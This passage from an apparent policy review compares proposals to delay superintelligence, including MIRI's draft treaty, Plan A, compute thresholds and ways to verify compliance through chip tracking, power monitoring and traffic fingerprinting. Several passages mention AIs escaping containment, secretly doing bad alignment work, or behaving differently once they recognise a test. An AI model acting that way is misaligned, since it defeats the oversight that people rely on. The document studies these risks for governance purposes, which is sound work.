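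Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks on that scale and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), the outcome with the greatest danger of a wider war.

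These are one researcher's guesses. One reader of the review thought the first was too low and put it at 90%, while another thought it too high, doubting that senior party leaders would find the danger plausible enough to risk a war. A commentary published by LawAI raises a more basic doubt. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, so a rival has less reason to attack. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries may take great risks to preserve their ability to strike, whoever is ahead.

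The standoff could also involve more than two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these objections really apply to racing to superintelligence, since rivals would have reasons to attack even if nobody had invented MAIM. This is partly true, but a doctrine can still make matters worse if it leads governments to prepare attacks and treat ambiguous intelligence as grounds for launching them. Rehman and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

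### What would a successful threat achieve?

Deterrence could at best delay a bid for dominance. The delay would be valuable if governments used the time well, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim much more. They hope MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. The simplest version needs no new treaty, but their more stable versions include verification and enforcement. In their account, states would use threats to reach an agreement and later to enforce it.

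Mazarr would rather have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would gather better intelligence, keep up with the other's technology, and hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. This approach would reduce the danger of war over a false alarm, and it resembles Frelinger and Mueller's plan for getting through the transition. Mazarr's proposal relies on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly. If an intelligence explosion gave one country a sudden advantage, the same defences would make its project harder to stop.

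Abecassis proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But some benefits of advanced AI would be lost or delayed, and governments would have to accept limits on work that was still far from superintelligence.

Sabotage does not make an AI system safe. It may give alignment researchers more time, but secrecy and fear of attack could make it harder for them to share what they learn. A project that continued after an attack might be less trustworthy. Delaney points out that China could tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the Americans unsure whether they could rely on it.

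Threats also don't establish when development may resume. Suppose deterrence held for three years and an American laboratory then announced that it had solved alignment. China would still have reason to sabotage the project, because a superintelligence that reliably obeyed the US government could be used against China. Before letting the work continue, China would want evidence that the system was safe and some guarantee about who would control it and for what purposes, and the two governments would have to negotiate both.

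## What would an international agreement have to limit?

If the United States and China agreed that nobody should build superintelligence yet, their officials would still have to decide what to forbid. A ban on superintelligence alone would be enforced too late, because inspectors could confirm a breach only once the system existed. Negotiators would therefore have to limit what goes into building it, such as training compute, the number of chips in one building, or research into better methods. They would also have to settle how long the limits last and what evidence would justify ending them.

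The two most detailed proposals differ on nearly everything an agreement would have to limit. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow progress so that superintelligence arrives in 2040.

### MIRI's halt

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty's practical limits are on compute. Governments would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so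 a government could not excuse an illegal run by claiming it had a harmless purpose.

The MIRI researchers would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer can at least estimate a run's compute in advance. Many leading companies do not publish these figures, though there are reasonable estimates for some open-weight models:

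| Training compute | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft: monitoring begins |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft: ban on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft: ban on new training |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk |
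| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's proposed cap on training |

A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. The draft lets people keep running these models, partly because nobody can recall weights the public has downloaded. But it forbids anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP, about 2.5% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

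Scher and colleagues set the main compute limit below the existing frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and developers will probably have better methods by the time any treaty takes effect. One precedent for such a limit is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The draft would let regulators allow bigger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety testing.

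Governments would also have to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full speed, they take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, but about two years to perform 10^24. Somebody who kept a cluster just under the limit could therefore break the training ban only very slowly, at least with today's methods.

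### Plan A's slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, its recommendation for what governments should do, as a year-by-year story. The story is not meant as a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the premise as a belief that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

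The plan Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez and Cox has four principles. Governments should prevent intelligence explosions to gain time, make companies publish their research, spread AI widely among companies and countries, and keep progress reversible so that the world returns to roughly its earlier position if the deal collapses.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and all new training pausing worldwide while governments negotiate. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says existing companies then resume training models for ordinary business, but under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. The two governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts.

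Researchers then put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. They keep them in data centres that the AIs should be unable to escape from, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander says the plan pauses at the human level because these precautions would not contain a superintelligence. Around 2040 the researchers are satisfied, and superintelligence follows, but the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

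Plan A considers a longer halt, which it calls Plan S, and is fairly sympathetic to it. Its main concern is that treaties do not last. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years and then fell apart. If an AI treaty is going to fail too, Plan A prefers that the race resume "sooner under good conditions, than later during a chaotic race". A long halt would also give a secret project more time to catch up. Plan A estimates that a country hiding about 1.5% of its own AI chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so it aims to finish before then.

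Even with the slowdown, change would feel very fast. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if governments adopted Plan A, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Three less detailed proposals

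The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in March 2025 would interfere least with ordinary development. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable, but companies could otherwise continue.

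Scher and colleagues think it is a mistake to wait for signs of danger. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Auditors could reduce this problem by testing models during training, but their tests would have to reveal a dangerous ability early enough, even in a model that hides it. The conditional treaty is attractive because it imposes little burden if the danger never appears.

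Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes two fixed caps that governments could lift only by international agreement. Nobody could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a system, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. His training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The running cap equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed, which is more than enough for today's services.

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not define where prohibited development begins. That was reasonable for a public appeal, since people can sign it without agreeing on a FLOP threshold, but negotiators would need a definition. Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as one way to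 provide it.

| Proposal | What it limits | For how long | What would end the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | New training above 10^24 FLOP, large unmonitored clusters, some AI research | No fixed end; potentially decades | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse |
| Plan A | Capability above a shared ceiling, unsafe training methods, secrecy about research | Until about 2040, or longer | Strong evidence that AI systems are aligned |
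| Conditional treaty | Large-scale development without audits | Oversight continues; pauses depend on risk | Auditors find the risk acceptable |
| Aguirre's caps | Training above 10^27 FLOP and running above 10^20 FLOP per second | No fixed end | International agreement |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No fixed end | Scientific consensus and public support |

According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to the scenario was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow it down. This objection is weaker against a capability ceiling, which restricts little until developers can reach it. If Erdil is right that full automation will most likely arrive around 2040, Plan A's ceiling might hold back few projects before then, although its publication rules would still be expensive for companies.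 MIRI's training limit would stop leading developers from building larger models from the first day, whether or not superintelligence was close.

### Limits on running models

When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they judged that simply running the AI systems of August 2025 would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Their draft therefore focuses on training and lets people keep using existing models. They warned that this would change if AI could automate a substantial part of AI research.

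Much of that change has happened, judging by OpenAI's and METR's recent figures on automated research. If governments signed the November 2025 draft today, companies would keep the models behind this progress. The draft's ban on certain research would still apply, but inspectors would have to tell whether a thousand copies of a model were being used to answer customers or to develop better ways to train the next model.

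Aguirre's running cap addresses a related danger by limiting how fast any one system can operate. It would do less to stop research by many separate copies, each well under the cap. Kokotajlo's proposal to reserve 80% of a company's compute for customers comes closer to doing that, since it limits the whole research effort. An agreement signed now would probably need a similar rule alongside any training threshold.

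### Why a fixed threshold erodes

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 10^26 FLOP today, a hundred times MIRI's limit. After t years it needs 10^26 / 3^t FLOP, so it slips under the limit when 3^t = 100:

t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A developer could then build the system legally, with approval, unless regulators had lowered the threshold or kept the new methods off the approved list. The draft includes a procedure for changing the threshold, so regulators could keep up by cutting it to a third of its level each year. But after another 4.2 years the same system would need only 10^22 FLOP, or about a week on 16 H100s. Below that point, regulators would have to monitor small clusters and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is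 possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

The rate matters a great deal:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Time from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Fivefold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Ninefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

The fivefold row matches Ball's estimate that efficiency improves by about 400% a year. The ninefold row shows what would happen if AI doubled the pace of research, fitting two years of threefold progress into one. The first two rows are closer to what a treaty might achieve by slowing research. Every row starts from 10^26 FLOP as an example, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take.

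Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at the usual threefold yearly rate. Members of a treaty who relied on the average rate might get no warning of the next jump.

The threefold figure comes from work that Ho and colleagues published in early 2024, before OpenAI's o-series models showed how much a system could gain by computing for longer before answering. Such gains may not be counted in the training total. MIRI's draft counts further training of a finished model towards a limit, but not better prompts or other methods that leave the weights unchanged. If one of these methods were worth a tenfold increase in training compute, the system in the example would fit under the 10^24 limit in 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

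A treaty might slow the erosion even without a research ban. The historical rate comes from a period when companies were very quickly adding researchers and the chips researchers need to test their ideas. Some improvements also work only at a large scale, so they would help little on a small cluster. Under a strict agreement, the annual fall would therefore probably be less than threefold, though it would probably not stop.

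### Should governments ban the research or publish it?

Because of this erosion, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, though they accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their draft covers work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading a training run across many small sites, and improving AI chips and how they are manufactured. Regulators would sort this work into controlled research, which they would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish.

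Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal, but this boundary would be hard to apply. For example, a team that taught a medical model to learn from far fewer patient records might also have found a way to train any model with less data. Under the draft, scientists could ask a specialist office for a ruling and report accidental discoveries to the authorities.

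Governments have restricted knowledge before. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb. AI research would be harder to contain than bomb design, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret programme, but admit that it might miss a small team developing an alternative kind of AI.

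Plan A does nearly the opposite. Under "total research transparency", anyone could see the same training code, model designs and experimental results as a company's researchers, and could run their own experiments. Companies would still keep customer data and model weights secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an evaluator at METR, describes how METR had to justify each request in advance by linking it to misalignment when it assessed the risks at several companies. It could not start with an open question, such as how a company trains its models, and follow up on whatever looked strange. If the research were public, outsiders could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

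Under Plan A, a method can be made public and still be banned. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while people are using it. The method could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety checks, because testers examine a model before its release and this one would keep changing afterwards. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue over the phone, and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States does the same.

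The ban would stop declared companies from using continual learning, but the results would already be public, so a secret project could read them. Plan A accepts this risk and tries to limit it. Companies that must publish a discovery cannot keep its profits to themselves, so they should have less reason to look for one, and regulators would steer them towards improvements that need a lot of compute. Mandatory publication may deter companies less than this suggests. Google published the transformer voluntarily, and a company can profit from being first even when everyone knows how its product works.

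The paper also recommends against releasing the weights of leading models, because a secret project could use those models to do its research. In the scenario's default trajectory, AI goes from matching top experts to superintelligence in only about two months. A project that obtained the weights of a model at the level of top experts would therefore have little left to do, whereas one that learned a new training method would still need the chips to use it.

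The policy researcher Séb Krier objects that forced publication would weaken property rights and the incentive to develop useful products. He also thinks the plan would let a small elite decide which research is allowed. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that publication would significantly reduce AI companies' profits. It replies that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices, and that outsiders could inspect the evidence for each ban. The review that quotes the 2031 episode objects instead that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes except bargaining between powerful states.

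Secrecy and publication guard against different failures. Publishing research is a serious mistake if the main danger is that somebody discovers a method cheap enough to run anywhere, because nobody can withdraw the discovery later. But it would help a great deal if the main danger is that leading companies miss flaws in their own systems or build in hidden loyalties. A government worried about both could let accredited inspectors from several countries see everything while the public saw only part of it. The METR evaluator expects to end up with something like this, and thinks it would work less well than full transparency but could still help considerably.

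### Should computing power keep growing?

Plan A relies on bigger computers for much of its progress because it considers them safer than new algorithms. A company with plenty of compute can run large models that reason in readable English, so it has less need for "neuralese", a more efficient internal code that people cannot follow.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to firewood piling up in a city threatened by fire. In the scenario he discusses, the world's compute increases about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) than in 2030. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be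 about 600 times faster (5^4 = 625), so an explosion that might have taken a year could be over within a day.

The one-day estimate is probably an exaggeration. As a reader of Davidson's post pointed out, some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has, and a year of research includes many of them. But even if an intelligence explosion took a few weeks, other governments would have far less time to respond than they have now. A country that broke the agreement could also use all the published methods that regulators had banned.

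Plan A's answer is to destroy the new chips if the deal collapses. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either country would go through with the destruction, because by then much of its economy would depend on those machines. (The same problem affects any agreement that needs drastic enforcement.)

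Davidson leans towards freezing hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. If such a deal broke down, the participants would have fewer chips to race with. But developers might turn to neuralese sooner, and secret projects can obtain leaked algorithmic improvements more easily than data centres. A comment beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly suggests restricting the supply of compute heavily and accepting some algorithmic progress. The commenter guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

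MIRI's draft would let factories keep producing AI chips as long as inspectors tracked them, though governments could cap annual production to stop any country from building up a stockpile. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, which might force a country that left the treaty to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Those benefits are real, but every extra chip shortens breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a forbidden system after abandoning the agreement.

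### What would let development resume?

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt they propose, though not as a final list. Alignment researchers would need a track record of several years of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. They could also demand progress on unemployment or the concentration of power before lifting the halt. They might then create a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further.

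The hardest of these conditions to meet may be the agreement that alignment methods work for superintelligence, because MIRI's halt is meant to prevent anyone from building one to test them on. Under the halt, alignment researchers could still learn a lot from existing models and small new ones, and regulators might allow larger runs for safety testing. But a method that works on today's models might fail on a system clever enough to recognise a test.

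Plan A lets researchers study more capable AIs and use them as assistants. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years if they were themselves aligned. Researchers would first have to establish that the AIs were not secretly doing bad work, which is itself a version of the alignment problem.

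MIRI's researchers consider it irresponsible to rely on AI to solve alignment quickly, because an AI capable enough to do so may already be too dangerous to trust. They accept that a very cautious version of the plan might succeed, and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they would prepare for a longer pause because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Governments could end a long pause early, whereas extending a short one would mean reopening negotiations just as companies were preparing to resume.

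Plan A offers a test for choosing between the two approaches. A long halt is better if the agreement is likely to last and if more capable AIs would add more danger than help. A managed slowdown is better if the agreement is fragile and if developers can safely use stronger AIs to study alignment. A government may well hold one belief that favors each approach. If it thinks the agreement is fragile and stronger AIs are dangerous, for example, neither plan suits it well. It might do best to halt for a few years, work on alignment and ways to check compliance in that time, and only then decide whether to raise the ceiling.

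The paper's preferred versions of Plan S are close to this. Companies would first stop making leading AIs more capable, and the world would take several years to agree on a safe way forward before companies resumed. Such a halt could start with fairly simple rules, because a threshold set in its first year would have had little time to erode. Governments would still need to agree on a test for ending the halt, preferably before it began. Otherwise, the companies and countries with the most to gain from resuming would have a strong incentive to declare the problem solved.

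## How could countries check that others comply?

An American president who stopped large training runs would want to know that China had stopped too, and Chinese leaders would want the same assurance about the United States. How sure they would need to be depends on how much they value winning the race to superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's examples, the required confidence ranges from about 11% to over 90%.

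*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for safety, because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough for inspectors to check directly whether a rival's AI is safe. Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, then largely means tracking chips. Inspectors would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, bring both into declared data centres and establish what they were being used for there. They would also look for undeclared projects.

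Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the options and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They think countries could eventually be confident that others are following rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary devices, and until they make substantial progress, a determined country could probably get around the technical checks.

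| Task | Available now | In development or early testing | Not yet available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity data | Chips that prove their own location | A count that both rivals accept |
| Track new chips | Export licences, trade statistics | Better tracing of resold chips | Joint American and Chinese audits of chip factories |
| Declare data centres | Site visits, power meters | Tamper-proof enclosures | An agreed international register |
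| Check what chips are doing | Inspectors on site | Current sensors, analysis of power use | A tested system for a whole data centre |
| Find secret projects | Intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Better analysis of open sources | A reliable way to detect small research teams |

### Finding the chips that already exist

Most AI chips are easy to find. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Satellites can photograph these sites, some of which need a power plant's whole output. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects governments to trace most of the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Overall, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

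To find chips, the draft by Scher and colleagues would combine company records and compulsory reporting with intelligence, monitoring of electricity use and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site. It would not rely on owners to come forward, because some would refuse and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Governments currently track chips much less well than this. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI data research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip can count as several. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. A data correction that Epoch AI published in April implies a world stock of around 20 million, of which the smuggled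 chips would be about 3%.

Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, whose owners Beijing could order to declare them. Washington would still have to check the declaration against incomplete records. Counts can also easily go wrong. Epoch AI effectively counted about a million H100-equivalents twice before correcting its figure. Governments would have better access to sales records than Epoch AI, but they would also be dealing with people trying to mislead them.

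Countries might eventually be able to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server could send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply within ten milliseconds, there and back, would put the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a US think tank, suggested requiring chip importers abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks too immature to rely on and want inspectors to have physical access.

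### Following new chips from the factory

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, can make them. Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors would follow the chips from factories to declared data centres. American export controls already do part of this, but the two countries do not audit each other's factories.

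A licence does not guarantee that a chip stays with the customer who bought it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how customs officials classify goods might explain some of it.

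Comparing trade records is cheap and needs no cooperation from smugglers, but it is slow. Epoch AI published this finding in September 2026, long after many of the shipments. Auditors could work much faster by checking the serial numbers of chips leaving the factory against those of chips arriving at declared sites.

### How many missing chips would matter?

MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but training never keeps it fully busy. At 50% utilisation, each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and 16 of them perform 8 × 10^15:

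10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

These times, to the draft's monitoring threshold and to its training ban, are twice as long as at full speed.

If the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and governments track 98.5% of them, 150,000 chips are untracked. Working together at the same utilisation, those chips would perform 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 3.7 hours.

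| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Share missing | Missing chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5% | 15,000 | 37 hours | 154 days |
| 10 million | 1.5% | 150,000 | 3.7 hours | 15 days |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 1.5 million | 22 minutes | 37 hours |
| 100 million | 0.15% | 150,000 | 3.7 hours | 15 days |

The time depends only on the number of missing chips. If the world's stock grew from 10 million to 100 million chips, governments would have to track 99.85% of it to keep the number unaccounted for at 150,000. Scher and colleagues therefore reject monitoring only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a negligible share of the stock.

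The table assumes that all the missing chips can work on one training run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 150,000 in one place would need more than 100 megawatts, not counting cooling, which other governments would probably notice. Chips spread over many sites are less conspicuous, but training is slower because data takes longer to move between them. Nobody knows how large this slowdown will remain, since researchers are getting better at distributed training.

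Even so, passing 10^24 FLOP would not give a hidden project a superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would also need chips for experiments and for running large numbers of AI researchers, and Plan A estimates that such a project would be more than a decade away from one.

The declared projects would start with about 66 times as much compute as the hidden one. They would also receive all the new chips, while the hidden stock would hardly grow. If declared compute increased a hundredfold, as it does between 2030 and 2033 in the scenario, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.015%. Plan A also favors improvements that need a lot of compute, which would widen the gap.

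This argument mainly concerns falling behind, so it applies better to a managed slowdown than to a halt. In a month, 150,000 hidden chips could do nearly 200 times as much computation as MIRI's draft allows for a training run. The argument also assumes that the agreement slows the search for better methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the same 150,000 chips could do after 4.2 years what 15 million can do today. "More than a decade" could then be much too optimistic.

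### Reading a data centre's electricity use

Once the chips are in declared data centres, inspectors need to know whether they are training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could do some of the checking, so fewer inspections would be needed.

Countries could also monitor data centres' electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference responds to customers' requests and has no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from passive sonar to follow this rhythm even as it drifts. In five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised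 training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site doing only permitted work. Combining readings over a longer period works better. Even with the most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues tried, a day of readings was enough to detect at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a computer model, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

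*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip, using 23.4 hours of recordings. Software learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

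Two earlier tests in 2026, which Kimpson summarises, used software that had learned from examples of both training and inference. It was 97% to 98% accurate on ordinary work, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% for some disguises it had not seen before. Software that learns only what permitted work looks like seems better, because inspectors do not have to predict how somebody might cheat.

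However, Kimpson's test covered one chip and a small model. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor with the same error rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Large training runs occupy many chips at once, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, but somebody still has to test this in a full data centre. The method also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording can cause almost constant alarms, which reveal the mistake, but a corrupted one can make the sensor miss training without any sign of a problem.

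### What is the model being used for?

Measuring electricity use can help inspectors tell training from inference, but it can't help them tell whether a finished model is serving customers or doing AI research. To enforce a cap on research compute, inspectors would need evidence of what the models had done.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The gateway would convert all the traffic into hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the original data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the computation and check that the operator had described it correctly.

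Inspectors would not need to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, checking a random sample of 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.01% are false, the chance falls to 27%. Sampling is therefore good at catching systematic cheating but much weaker against rare violations, so a treaty would also have to limit how much damage a few false records could hide.

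Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published their design. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to take the results of a secret computation out of the building, but would not directly prevent the computation. Building the secure facility and providing guards to look for undeclared connections are separate problems.

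Plan A would add physical limits. Training a model requires much faster connections between racks of chips than running a trained model for customers does, so inspectors could restrict those connections. They could also wipe the racks' memory periodically to remove any partly trained model. In a first test, Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and apparently still missed part of its storage.

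Security features inside the chips could provide the most detailed evidence, according to Baker and colleagues, because a chip could record its own activity. Some suitable features are already common. But China would have to trust an American company's chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey's conclusion that no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture. Governments might also have to replace many existing chips. External sensors are probably the better starting point, since engineers could add some of them to existing data centres.

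### Secrets that inspectors should not learn

A data centre may hold valuable model weights, customers' private messages and military plans, all of which a rival's inspectors would have good reasons to steal. Baker and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information as one of the main harms that verification could cause, separate from its effects on civilian privacy.

The simplest instruments are the least intrusive. A power meter on the building, for example, doesn't reveal the wording of conversations. The gateway design also protects the operator, because an optical splitter would send the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The operator could then confirm that the inspectors were receiving only hashes. Neither country would have to trust a processor that the other controlled.

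The problem comes back when inspectors ask to check a record, because the original data then has to go to the secure facility and the operator has to trust that the data will not leak from there. Baker and colleagues say governments still need to build small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Plan A's publication rules would ease this problem for research, but not for model weights or customers' data.

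Military data centres are harder to check. If a treaty exempted them, 150,000 chips at an exempt site would be as dangerous as 150,000 hidden ones. Negotiators could cap the number of chips at exempt sites, or limit monitoring there to external sensors, but armed forces might object even to that.

Scher and colleagues point to two encouraging precedents. Under the START I treaty, Washington and Moscow shared data from missile tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites, must protect industrial secrets but still publishes regular, detailed reports. AI inspectors would probably need to see more, but a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory should expect less access than METR had at Anthropic.

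### Looking for people as well as machines

Counting chips and metering power will not reveal research that a few people do on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems. They propose interviewing these researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs the draft permits, because an unfamiliar method there would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

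Governments could start whistleblower programmes now, without any new technology. Their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with 20 members and about 87% with 200. These figures assume that people decide independently. A government hiding a project would choose loyal staff and might threaten their families, so the real chances could be much lower.

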